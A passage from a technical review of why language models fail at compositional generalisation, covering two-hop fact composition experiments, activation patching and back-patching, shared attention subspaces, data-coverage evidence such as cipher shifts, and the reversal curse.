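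Ablation means removing part of the network, for example by setting an attention head's weights on all tokens to zero, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Removing almost any part can lower accuracy, so researchers need to compare that drop with the effect of removing other parts of the same size.

Both methods test whether the rest of the network depends on a state or a component. If a patch corrects a wrong answer, it shows that the state's form or location mattered, but not why training produced that form or location.

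### Facts that training never combined

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on an artificial network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. They randomly set aside 5% as isolated facts, which appear in training only on their own. The other 38,000 are linked facts, which also appear in two-hop training questions, where the model must combine two facts. One experiment used 7.2 such questions per linked fact, or about 273,600. The model reads a question as three tokens, such as "Ada, mother, birthplace", and must output the answer, "Cork".

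After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions that combined linked facts. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger models and larger networks of facts gave the same result.

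Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much the model has to store. Memorising every training example separately takes 313,600 entries, while looking up one fact and then another takes at most 80,000, even if the model stores each fact twice. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the improvement did come sooner with stronger weight decay. It also came sooner with more two-hop questions per fact.

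To see how the trained model worked, the team changed one word of a question, saved the resulting hidden states, and patched them one at a time into a run on the original question. They also multiplied hidden states by the unembedding matrix to see which token each state most resembled. In the fully trained model, the lower layers looked up Ada's mother and stored "Berta" in the hidden state at the word "mother" in layer 5 of 8. The upper layers then looked up Berta's birthplace. Early in training, the layer-5 state already contained "Berta", but changing it hardly affected the answer.

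The upper layers therefore need their own copy of Berta's birthplace. Training favors storing a copy there only if the birthplace is the second step of some training question, which is never true of an isolated fact. The model can still answer "Where was Berta born?" from the copy in its lower layers. For questions about isolated facts, Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge entity and second relation in the layer-5 states. This information had reached the upper layers, but the birthplace was not stored there.

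### Comparing two facts instead of chaining them

The same kind of model can use isolated facts to make comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, and asked it to compare two entities. After long training, it also compared entities correctly when the relevant facts were isolated. The lower layers can look up both entities' ages at the same time, and the upper layers only have to compare them, so the model doesn't need a second copy of any fact.

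The team then tested the storage explanation more directly by making the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that any fact stored in the lower half of the network was also available in the upper half. With this change, the model did learn to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than linked ones.

This is good evidence that the failure depends on where the model stores facts. But sharing weights may also change the geometry, because it pushes both halves of the network to read and write hidden states in the same format. A cleaner test would insert the missing birthplaces into the upper layers of an ordinary model without altering its hidden states at layer 5.

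### Which fact has to be familiar in combination

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in questions where both facts were isolated. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the same numbers of entities, facts and training questions, but tested each combination of isolated and non-isolated facts separately, with 3,000 questions for each. The table shows the results for our example.

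| "Ada's mother is Berta" | "Berta was born in Cork" | Does the model learn to combine them? |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Linked | Yes, after it has memorised the training data |
| Isolated | Linked | Yes, but later |
| Linked | Isolated | No |
| Isolated | Isolated | No |

In another experiment, the team removed every training question that used certain linked facts as the second step. Training still included these facts on their own and as first steps. The model failed on new questions that needed them as second steps, while its accuracy on other questions didn't change. In the ordinary setup, the more often a fact appeared as a second step in training, the sooner the model learned to use it that way.

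This experiment also limits what geometry can explain. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at "mother" is identical in "Ada, mother, birthplace" and "Ada, mother, employer". If the model gets the employer right and the birthplace wrong, the position of that state can't explain the difference. The last token's hidden state could still be badly placed, but a simpler explanation is that the upper layers don't store the birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes failures at the second step to a mismatch between layers.

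### Clusters around the bridge entity

Geometry seems to matter more when the mother fact is isolated and the birthplace fact is linked. The upper layers can then look up Berta's birthplace, but only if the lower layers represent "Berta" in a form the upper layers can use.

Ye and colleagues located this hidden state with a strict form of patching. For example, they would save the state at "mother" in "Ada, mother, birthplace" and insert it at "sister" in "Dora, sister, employer". If the state represents Berta, the model should then name Berta's employer, which answers neither original question. They counted a patch as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer. Patching worked mainly in the middle layers, at the token for the first relation, and almost never in a model that had only memorised its training data. A patch that merely disrupted the computation would be very unlikely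 to produce Berta's employer, so this is strong evidence that later layers use the state as a representation of Berta.

The researchers then tested whether they could read the bridge entity directly from these states. The table gives success rates in per cent at three stages of training.

| How the model reaches the bridge entity | Only memorises | Combines linked facts | Also uses isolated first facts |
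|---|---|---|---|
| Through a linked fact | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Through an isolated fact | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |

At the first stage, the bridge entity was readable from most states, though the model could not yet combine facts. Ye and colleagues conclude that readability doesn't explain when a model can use the information. That is mostly right, although readability in the second row rises from 81.3% to 99.8% as the model learns to use isolated first facts. The team also read the state after letting the model's remaining layers process it. This recovered 98.6% of the entities in the middle column of that row, so nearly all the information was there before the model could use it for two-hop questions.

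The clustering of hidden states matched accuracy more closely. Different first facts can lead to the same bridge entity. For example, Berta might be both Ada's mother and Carl's boss. For each entity, Ye and colleagues averaged the hidden states reached through linked facts and measured the cosine similarity of individual states to this average. States reached through linked facts clustered around the average as the model learned to combine linked facts. States reached through isolated facts moved towards the same average later, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first fact.

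This makes sense if the upper layers learn to look up Berta's birthplace from states that point in one direction. An isolated fact may produce a "Berta" state that points in a different direction, so the lookup fails even though another method can read the name from that state. The theory of factored representations makes a similar prediction because it requires each part to be represented the same way in every combination.

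Ye and colleagues call clustering necessary but not sufficient for success, and they have good evidence that it isn't sufficient. When they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, its accuracy at combining linked facts did not closely follow the clustering, and the model still had to learn the second lookup.

They have weaker evidence that clustering is necessary, because they never broke up the clusters to see whether accuracy fell. In the small model, clustering and accuracy both rose during training. The larger model provides somewhat better evidence, because its accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact and the similarity of those states to the centre rose and fell together during training.

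Changing the training data changed both the geometry and the accuracy. In one experiment, when 80% of the facts were linked, states reached through isolated facts joined the clusters, and the model learned to use those facts as first steps. When 50% or 30% were linked, neither happened. In a separate experiment, the model saw linked facts only inside two-hop questions, never on their own, and its accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact stayed near chance.

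These results are consistent with the training data affecting the answers by changing the geometry, but also with the geometry merely changing alongside the answers. One test would be to take the model trained with 50% linked facts and apply the same rotation to every state reached through an isolated fact, moving these states towards the right clusters. A rotation improved the verdicts in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment on claims in different languages. If it also corrected the answers here, the states must already have contained the information in a form the model couldn't use.

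### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

Researchers don't control the training data of ordinary language models, but they can edit the hidden states. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues did this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with six Llama and Pythia models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped questions that a model could answer with "Imagine" or "performer" left out. Their main tests used 202 to 595 failures per model, in which the model could state both facts but not combine them.

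To find the bridge entity, they copied hidden states into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe what each state represents. At the last token of phrases like "the performer of Imagine", this identified the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, and in 46% to 75% of the successes. Many of the failures therefore can't be due to the model not finding the bridge entity.

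Biran and colleagues suggest that models often find the bridge entity too late, when the few remaining layers may not store the second fact. The evidence on timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the other models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

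They tested the idea with a method they call back-patching. They run the model on a question and save one token's hidden state at a late layer, say layer 20. They then rerun the question and replace that token's state at an earlier layer, say layer 10, with the saved one. The saved state passes through the layers in between a second time, including lower layers that may store the missing fact. Both runs use the same prompt, so the edit adds no outside information.

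Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of failures would count as repaired. The attempts aren't independent, so this calculation overstates the problem, but it shows why the experiment needed a control. The paper also reports that back-patching kept 100% of correct answers correct, but that result uses the same counting rule, so it doesn't show that a typical patch is harmless.

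*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) added a control by also inserting a state from another question with a different answer. It tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions, chose the two best pairs, and tested them again. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model was right with the late state from the same question than with the control state.

| Test | Layer 16 to layer 13 | Layer 19 to layer 10 |
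|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions used to choose the pairs | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | 8.6 | −1.0 |

The paper concludes that effects this small and unstable don't reliably show where a model computes the second step. Moving the state from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control every time, so that effect may be real. But in the first two runs, the model was right in 29% to 36% of cases even with a state from the wrong question. Most of the right answers after a patch therefore didn't require relevant information in the patched state. If the same is true of the models in "Hopping Too Late", its repair rates greatly overstate how many failures come from finding the bridge entity too late.

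Back-patching changes which layers process a saved vector, but not the vector itself. Even a large, reliable effect would therefore not show that the hidden states were badly arranged. If back-patching corrected the model's errors, that would favour Wang and colleagues' explanation that the second fact is missing from the layers that need it.

### A subspace shared by early and late attention heads

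Combining information across layers also requires later layers to read what earlier ones have written. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) studied this in a simple copying task. After the text "A B C … A B", a model should predict C. An attention head in an early layer adds information to the state of C showing that the previous token was B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to find C and copy it. This works only if the early head writes in directions that the later head reads.

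Song and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences with a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested it on segments of 25 tokens with different token frequencies. After about 2,000 steps, its errors dropped sharply on both familiar and unfamiliar sequences. At the same time, the directions the first layer writes became aligned with those the second layer reads. When the repeated training segments came from a pool of fewer than 740, models did not learn to copy new segments well within 20,000 steps.

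The team then tested pretrained language models on prompts with names replaced by symbols, such as "Then, &^ and #$ had a long argument. Afterwards &^ said to", where the answer is "#$". *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (Zhong, 2025), a talk on this work, reports that six models with 7 to 11 billion parameters always chose correctly between two ordinary names, and chose correctly between two symbols 84% to 100% of the time. The models did worse when symbols replaced category labels such as "sport" and "plant", scoring 45% to 90%, where guessing would give 33%.

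Song and colleagues ablated 50 induction heads in each model and, as a control, 50 random heads. Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy on prompts with symbols much more than removing random heads did, but had little effect on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that models can complete ordinary prompts from memorised associations but need induction heads for unfamiliar ones.

A further edit tested whether these heads share a small subspace. An attention head scores how relevant an earlier token with state y is to the current token with state x by computing xᵀWy, where W is a matrix of learned weights. The researchers stacked the W matrices of the main induction heads and found the directions that these heads read most strongly. They kept 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, and about 5% of the dimensions in larger models. If the columns of V are these directions, VVᵀy is the part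 of y inside the subspace. They then edited a quarter of all the attention heads in one of two ways:

- **Keep:** replace W with WVVᵀ, so that scores depend only on the part of y inside the subspace.
- **Remove:** replace W with W(I − VVᵀ), so that scores depend only on the part of y outside it.

For example, if the subspace is the first coordinate axis of a plane and y is (3, 4), "keep" leaves (3, 0) and "remove" leaves (0, 4).

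Removing the subspace greatly reduced accuracy at copying random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text. Keeping only the subspace reduced accuracy mildly, though this discarded about 95% of the dimensions. A small subspace therefore carries most of what the heads need for this task.

The large drop after removal is less informative than it looks because the team computed the subspace from the induction heads' own matrices, so removing it disables those heads almost by construction. Removing the strongest directions of other heads would be a useful control. In another experiment, which had a better control, the team swapped W matrices among induction heads and the model's predictions barely changed. Replacing them with matrices from randomly chosen other heads made the predictions much worse, so different induction heads seem to read the same format.

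Song and colleagues propose that models generally combine information through such shared subspaces, which they call the common bridge representation hypothesis. In our example, lower layers would write "Berta" into a subspace that the upper layers read. The hypothesis would fit the clusters that Ye and colleagues found. However, Song and colleagues tested it only on tasks such as copying and inferring what symbols stand for, not on two-hop questions about stored facts.

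Their edits show that geometry matters when a model succeeds, but not that models fail on unfamiliar inputs because the hidden states leave the subspace. To test that, researchers could take the symbol prompts that a model gets wrong, check whether the relevant states lie outside the subspace, and move them back in. The experiment with different pools of segments suggests that the training data determine whether the layers align, which would make geometry a mediator between the data and the model's performance.

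Models may combine more than tokens in this way. *Function induction and task generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Several attention heads each contribute part of the instruction to add one, through a mechanism that resembles induction heads. The model also uses this mechanism for addition in base 8, which may help explain why worked examples improved GPT-4's addition in unusual bases so much.

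### Facts in the prompt and written steps

If models failed at two-hop questions only because facts were missing from their upper layers, putting the facts in the prompt should help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gives three people's birth years and states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. For example, given that Berta was born in 1952 and that Ada was born in the same year as Berta, the model has to give Ada's birth year directly.

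None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest ones began to show some advantage, but it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The models didn't need to recall any facts from their weights, so missing copies of facts in those weights can't explain the failure. Perhaps ordinary text rarely provides enough training signal for a model to learn to combine facts without writing out the steps. These models also had far less training than the leading commercial ones, which may do better.

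Models that write out their reasoning can avoid both problems found in the small transformers. Once a model has written "Ada's mother is Berta", Berta's name is part of the input and passes through every layer from the bottom. The lower layers can then look up her birthplace just as they would for "Where was Berta born?", so the upper layers don't need a second copy of that fact. The name also enters the network as the same token vectors however the model arrived at it, so states reached by different routes no longer need to cluster. The results from small transformers are therefore weak evidence about a model that writes out every step, provided it can recall each fact separately.

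Written reasoning still depends on passing information between layers. Song and colleagues ablated 250 of the 5,120 attention heads in Llama 2 70B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with written solutions. They used the ordinary problems, not versions with symbols. Accuracy fell from 59% to 1% without the top induction heads, but only to 50% without the same number of random heads. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 89% to 51% without the induction heads and to 87% without random ones. They suggest that the model needs induction heads to copy earlier results into later steps.

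Combining facts silently is also useful to models that write out their reasoning, because a single written step may draw on several facts. "Physics of Language Models" points out that a model able to combine two facts per step could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps. The experiments on small transformers are most relevant to what happens within one such step. Even there, Ye and colleagues describe their results as preliminary guidance, because large language models store much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently.

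## Data coverage as the explanation

The simplest alternative to a geometric explanation is that models fail where their training data provide little coverage. Data coverage means how often, and in how many forms, the training data contain what a test requires. A model trained on thousands of sums in base 10 and only a handful in base 9 has had little chance to learn base-9 addition, and on this view the lack of examples fully explains its failures.

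Data coverage would explain why GPT-4 added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. It also accounts for many results that seem to be about geometry. When Ye and colleagues changed which facts their small models saw in combination, the clusters of hidden states and the models' answers changed together. Someone who favors the coverage explanation can therefore accept every correlation between geometry and failure and still argue that sparse training data caused both.

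In its strict form, the claim is that once we know an input's coverage c, its geometry g adds no information about errors:

P(error | c, g) = P(error | c).

To refute the coverage explanation, a study must find different error rates on inputs that have equal coverage and difficulty but different geometry. To show that geometry causes the difference, the researchers must also change the geometry themselves. They must choose their measure of coverage in advance, because otherwise they could attribute any failure to thin data and no result could refute the explanation.

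### Counting what a corpus contains

Some developers publish their training data, so outsiders can count how often a phrase appears in it. The Infini-gram index lets them do this without reading the whole corpus. It sorts all positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, which puts every occurrence of a phrase in one block. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a search that halves the remaining range at each step finds either end of the block in about 40 steps, and the distance between the ends is the count.

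Exact-match counts miss paraphrases, so they can be too low. "Berta was born in Cork" and "Cork, the birthplace of Berta" state the same fact without sharing any two consecutive words.

Counts can also overstate coverage. The number 24, for example, appears in "24 hours a day" far more often than in any multiplication. Averaging counts can also let one common phrase outweigh many missing sequences. The six-token score that Haller and colleagues used is the logarithm of an average count. If nine of a text's ten six-token sequences never occur in the corpus and the tenth is a stock phrase that occurs a million times, the text scores 11.5 with natural logarithms. A text whose ten sequences each occur a thousand times scores only 6.9, though nearly everyone would call it better covered.

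### Frequent numbers and common ciphers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study to count terms in a model's training data. The researchers counted how often each whole number occurs in the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and compared its accuracy when the first number was among the most frequent tenth with its accuracy when the first number was among the least frequent tenth.

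With two worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 77.6 percentage points, so the model must have got at least 77.6% right for the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the least frequent. With sixteen examples, the gap was still 73.3 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

However, frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and anyone would find it easier to multiply by 10 than by 87. For addition, where the size of a number matters less, the gap was only 16.8 points, though the model's high average accuracy of 88% also limited how large the gap could be. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that other differences between the numbers may contribute.

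In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) controlled difficulty better by pairing common tasks with rare ones that need the same steps. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "fdw" with a shift of 3. A shift of 2 is no harder to undo, but people have written more about a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. In C4, a large corpus of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with each of these shifts and less than 3% with any other. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on this and other pairs.

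| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3: 76 | Shift of 2: 2 |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76 | From second letters: 3 |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33 | (7/5)x + 31: 0 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80 | Reverse order: 32 |

Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting alphabetically. C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, but about as many mentions of ascending order for numbers as of descending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

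The match between counts and accuracy isn't perfect. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, because people use it on message boards to hide text such as spoilers, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that texts explaining ciphers mostly use the smaller shifts. If so, a model may learn more from an explanation than from many bare examples, and a single count doesn't separate the two. The researchers also had to use C4 and the Pile as stand-ins for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published.

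### The same tasks on later models

These gaps shrank quickly. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o enciphered English words and enciphered nonsense words. The table shows the percentage of words it decoded correctly when it could write out its steps.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |

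GPT-4o handled uncommon shifts far better than GPT-4 had, although the prompts differ. The advantage of Caesar's shift of 3 also vanished for nonsense words. Each figure comes from 25 texts, so the differences within the second row could easily be chance. If practice with a shift of 3 had taught the model that task in general, it should have helped with nonsense words too. Musawi and Lu think the model memorised how particular English words look in that cipher. The model may also have used its knowledge of English to correct slips, though that would help at every shift.

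When asked for a Python function instead, GPT-4o wrote code that decoded every text correctly at every shift, but the answers it gave alongside the code were often wrong. It could write the general rule as code and still fail to apply it. Data coverage can explain this, because the web has many programs for shift ciphers but few worked decodings with a shift of 9. But "coverage of shift ciphers" is too vague to predict anything, so the explanation must specify which form of the task the data cover.

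*Embers of Autoregression* tested each pair of tasks at only one level of difficulty. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored about equally on the common and rare versions. They suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it did about equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was ordinary English, but better on 13 when the sentence was an improbable string of words.

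The rare tasks also sometimes took more reasoning. The model formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second-letter version. For sorting and two other tasks, the amount of reasoning hardly differed between the common and rare versions.

Thin coverage can therefore still affect a model that no longer makes errors. The best models of late 2026 may show no gap on such simple tasks. They got nearly all the questions right on the exam by Kelly and colleagues, which includes sorting and manipulating symbols by rule. But nobody has counted how common those tasks are in training data. Smaller models still favour some ciphers over others. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small Gemma and Llama models which shift had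 produced a string of random letters. Each model had clear favourites, although every shift was equally plausible. The test measures what a model guesses without evidence, which needn't match what it can decode.

### Setting coverage by hand

Researchers who write the training data themselves can separate the effect of coverage from the effects of whatever varies with it, which counting can't do. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to apply operations such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters, and to write out the intermediate steps.

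The tests then used problems that differed from the training data in task (new combinations of operations), length (shorter or longer strings) or prompt format. The models were nearly perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on but did much worse when any of the three changed, often while writing steps that looked sensible. A small amount of further training on the new kind of problem restored much of the lost performance.

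This is causal evidence that coverage matters, at least for very small models, because the researchers chose the training data. The experiments that withheld combinations of facts support the same conclusion. Neither result rules out geometry as a cause, though, since the extra data may have worked by rearranging the hidden states.

Researchers can control coverage on a larger scale by training only on text from before a certain date. Talkie and its sister models were trained on text from before 1931, which contained no computer programs. The only Python exercises they solved needed one line of code or a small change to a sample program. This is roughly what we would expect if data coverage explains the failures.

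### Before and after the training cutoff

Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which its developers collected no more text. If a model does worse on material from after its cutoff than on older material, researchers often conclude that it had memorised the older material.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff depends on how the questions are written. The team collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had a language model turn their theorems into 1,643 problems, each needing several steps of reasoning. Eight models did no worse on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average scored 2.2 points higher. The team also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers' abstracts. On these, accuracy fell after the cutoff in every model tested, by 0.7 to 5.3 points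 when a language model judged the answers.

Filling in a blank and deriving a result require different abilities, so that comparison changes more than the wording. A second test on programming problems comes closer to changing only the wording. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems published after their cutoffs. When a model reworded all the problems so that the same solutions still worked, there was no longer a clear drop. On questions about events listed in Wikipedia, however, rewording only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

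Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the answers in OLMo 2 7B, whose training data are public. They used an influence function, which estimates how much a model's answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. They took 40 papers that the model had trained on and ranked them by influence among 10,000 training documents. The right paper came first in 31 of 40 cases for fill-in questions and in 7 of 40 for rewritten questions. Some of this difference is bound to come from shared wording, because the fill-in questions repeat most of the abstract. But 7 in 40 is still far above the 1 in 10,000 expected by chance, so the model does draw on the paper for some rewritten questions.

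A drop in performance on material published after the training cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained well on the subject, because the only difference may be less familiar wording. The absence of a drop is equally weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter, because a theorem from 2025 usually rests on methods published long before, which the training data may cover well.

Facts that have changed are a better case, since nobody can derive them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that twelve models answered nearly all questions about long-settled changes correctly but did worse on recent ones, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o scored 76%. For a recent change, the training data contain years of text with the old answer and little with the new one. The recent questions may also just be harder, as the paper acknowledges.

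### Topics with more coverage

One finding seems to be direct evidence against the coverage explanation. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues measured how quickly true and false statements became inseparable under odd wording in each of MMLU's 57 topics. Topics with low perplexity, which they took as a sign of good coverage, were no more robust than others. They conclude that more training text on a subject may do little to improve robustness. Two of their examples illustrate both this result and a problem with it.

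| | Electrical engineering | High school US history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before any change | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| Score for six-token counts | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Average statement length | 18.6 | 215.0 |
| AUC before any change | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Slope as perplexity rises | −0.20 | −1.80 |

Perplexity is a poor measure of coverage here. The history questions include long passages, and the start of a passage makes the rest easier to predict, even if the model has read little history. The five least robust topics are also the five with the longest statements. Electrical engineering has less separability to lose because its AUC starts not far above 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

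The slopes also depend on the scale of perplexity, as they do in comparisons between models, which favours topics where perplexity starts high. Multiplying each slope by the topic's starting perplexity roughly corrects for this. With the five longest topics excluded, the eight topics with the highest six-token scores have slopes 2.2 times as steep as the eight with the lowest before the correction, and 1.3 times as steep after it.

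So most of the apparent harm from coverage comes from the method, though the corrected figures still show no benefit. A benefit may be too much to expect, because only coverage of a topic in text with typos is relevant to this test. There are a great many books on US history, for example, but nearly all of them have few typos.

### Models with the same data

Comparisons between models trained on the same data are better evidence that coverage isn't the whole explanation, because differences in coverage can't explain why those models behave differently. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same pictures, and the classifiers transferred differently to new classes. Wang and colleagues' small transformer learned to combine isolated facts once its layers shared weights.

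Ahmad and colleagues improved models' verdicts by rotating hidden states without changing the training data, so the strict claim that geometry adds nothing is also false in at least one case.

Data coverage is probably the main reason a model fails on one input and succeeds on another of equal difficulty. The cipher results are hard to explain without it, and Zhao and colleagues' models failed on inputs beyond the range of their training data. But coverage doesn't determine how a model will use its data, and it leaves open whether sparse data cause failures through the arrangement of hidden states.

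### Holding coverage fixed

An experiment on small transformers could separate the effects of data coverage and geometry. It could use the artificial facts from Ye and colleagues, in the version where only half of them are linked. In that version, the states reached through isolated facts such as "Ada's mother is Berta" stayed outside the clusters, and the model never learned to answer two-hop questions that start from those facts.

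Researchers could train 40 models on the same examples in the same order, from different random starting weights. For 20 models, they would add a term to the loss that pulls each state reached through an isolated fact towards the right cluster. For the other 20, they would apply the same term only to states reached through linked facts, which cluster without it. The term adds no facts, since the training data already include the fact that Berta is Ada's mother.

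If only coverage matters, the two groups should fail equally often on the withheld questions, but if geometry matters, the first group should do better. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 10 · √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.2 points. A real difference of 10 points would therefore be easy to detect.

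The extra term also changes the training objective, so the experiment needs a second step, which is to rotate the states from isolated facts away from their clusters after training. This rotation preserves the distances among those states and therefore the information in them. If the first group then loses its advantage, its later layers depended on the arrangement. Both groups must also do equally well on single facts and familiar questions, because otherwise the extra term may only have sped up learning.

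Two more groups of models, trained with 80% of the facts linked, would test whether coverage has its effect by changing the geometry. These models should learn to use the isolated facts without help. If the same rotation reduced their performance to that of the models with less data, most of the benefit of the extra data would have come from its effect on the geometry.

Three experiments contain parts of this design, but none combines a fixed training set with a deliberate change in geometry and a test on withheld combinations. Li, Li and colleagues changed the geometry while keeping the data fixed, but tested only on text from familiar sources. Wang and colleagues kept the facts fixed, but sharing weights also changed where the model stored them. Ahmad and colleagues rotated the states of trained models whose training data they had not chosen.

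## Training objective, optimisation and architecture as the explanation

Models trained on the same data can generalise differently, so data coverage can't be the only cause of failure. The other candidates are the training objective, the optimisation method, and the architecture, including how it processes input. Each could cause failures directly or by giving the hidden states a poor geometry. The reversal curse is a good test case because researchers have tried several competing explanations on it.

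### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name first for some facts and always with the description first for others. The table shows percentage accuracy on new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
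|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When asked who directed the film, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that were also trained on other facts stated in both orders. Yet a model such as GPT-4 is capable of the logical inference, since it can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt.

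Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent, it named the celebrity child for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This test is weaker because the web has far more text about celebrities than about their parents. Thin data coverage could therefore explain the gap, but not the results for invented facts, where the researchers controlled the data. Queen and Zou found that the reversal curse has weakened in newer models but not disappeared.

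### Left-to-right prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame the training objective. For a text with two parts, x₁ and then x₂, next-token training maximises

log p(x₁, x₂) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁).

The sentence "Ada's mother is Berta" therefore trains the model to predict Berta from Ada, but not Ada from Berta. In principle the model could work out the reverse from Bayes' rule,

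p(x₁ | x₂) = p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₁) / p(x₂),

but nothing in training makes the network do this calculation.

Kitouni and colleagues tested several objectives on artificial pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Objective | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 100 | 0 |
| The same, with each text also reversed token by token | 100 | 0 |
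| Fill in a fixed share of hidden tokens | 21 | 22 |
| Fill in a randomly varying share of hidden tokens | 100 | 100 |

Reversing the tokens doesn't help because it also reverses the names. "Daphne Barrington" becomes "Barrington Daphne", so the model is never trained to produce the name in its normal order after the description. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the text but kept names intact, and their models did far better on reversed questions.

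The last objective in the table, which trains the model to predict any part of a text from any other part, helped less with real text. On questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised a small model's accuracy on reversed questions from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 14% to 11%.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, but never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy on reversed questions was zero on all three datasets, compared with 100%, 86% and 60% with ordinary masking. The model therefore has to be trained to predict that name, and seeing the text on both sides is not enough.

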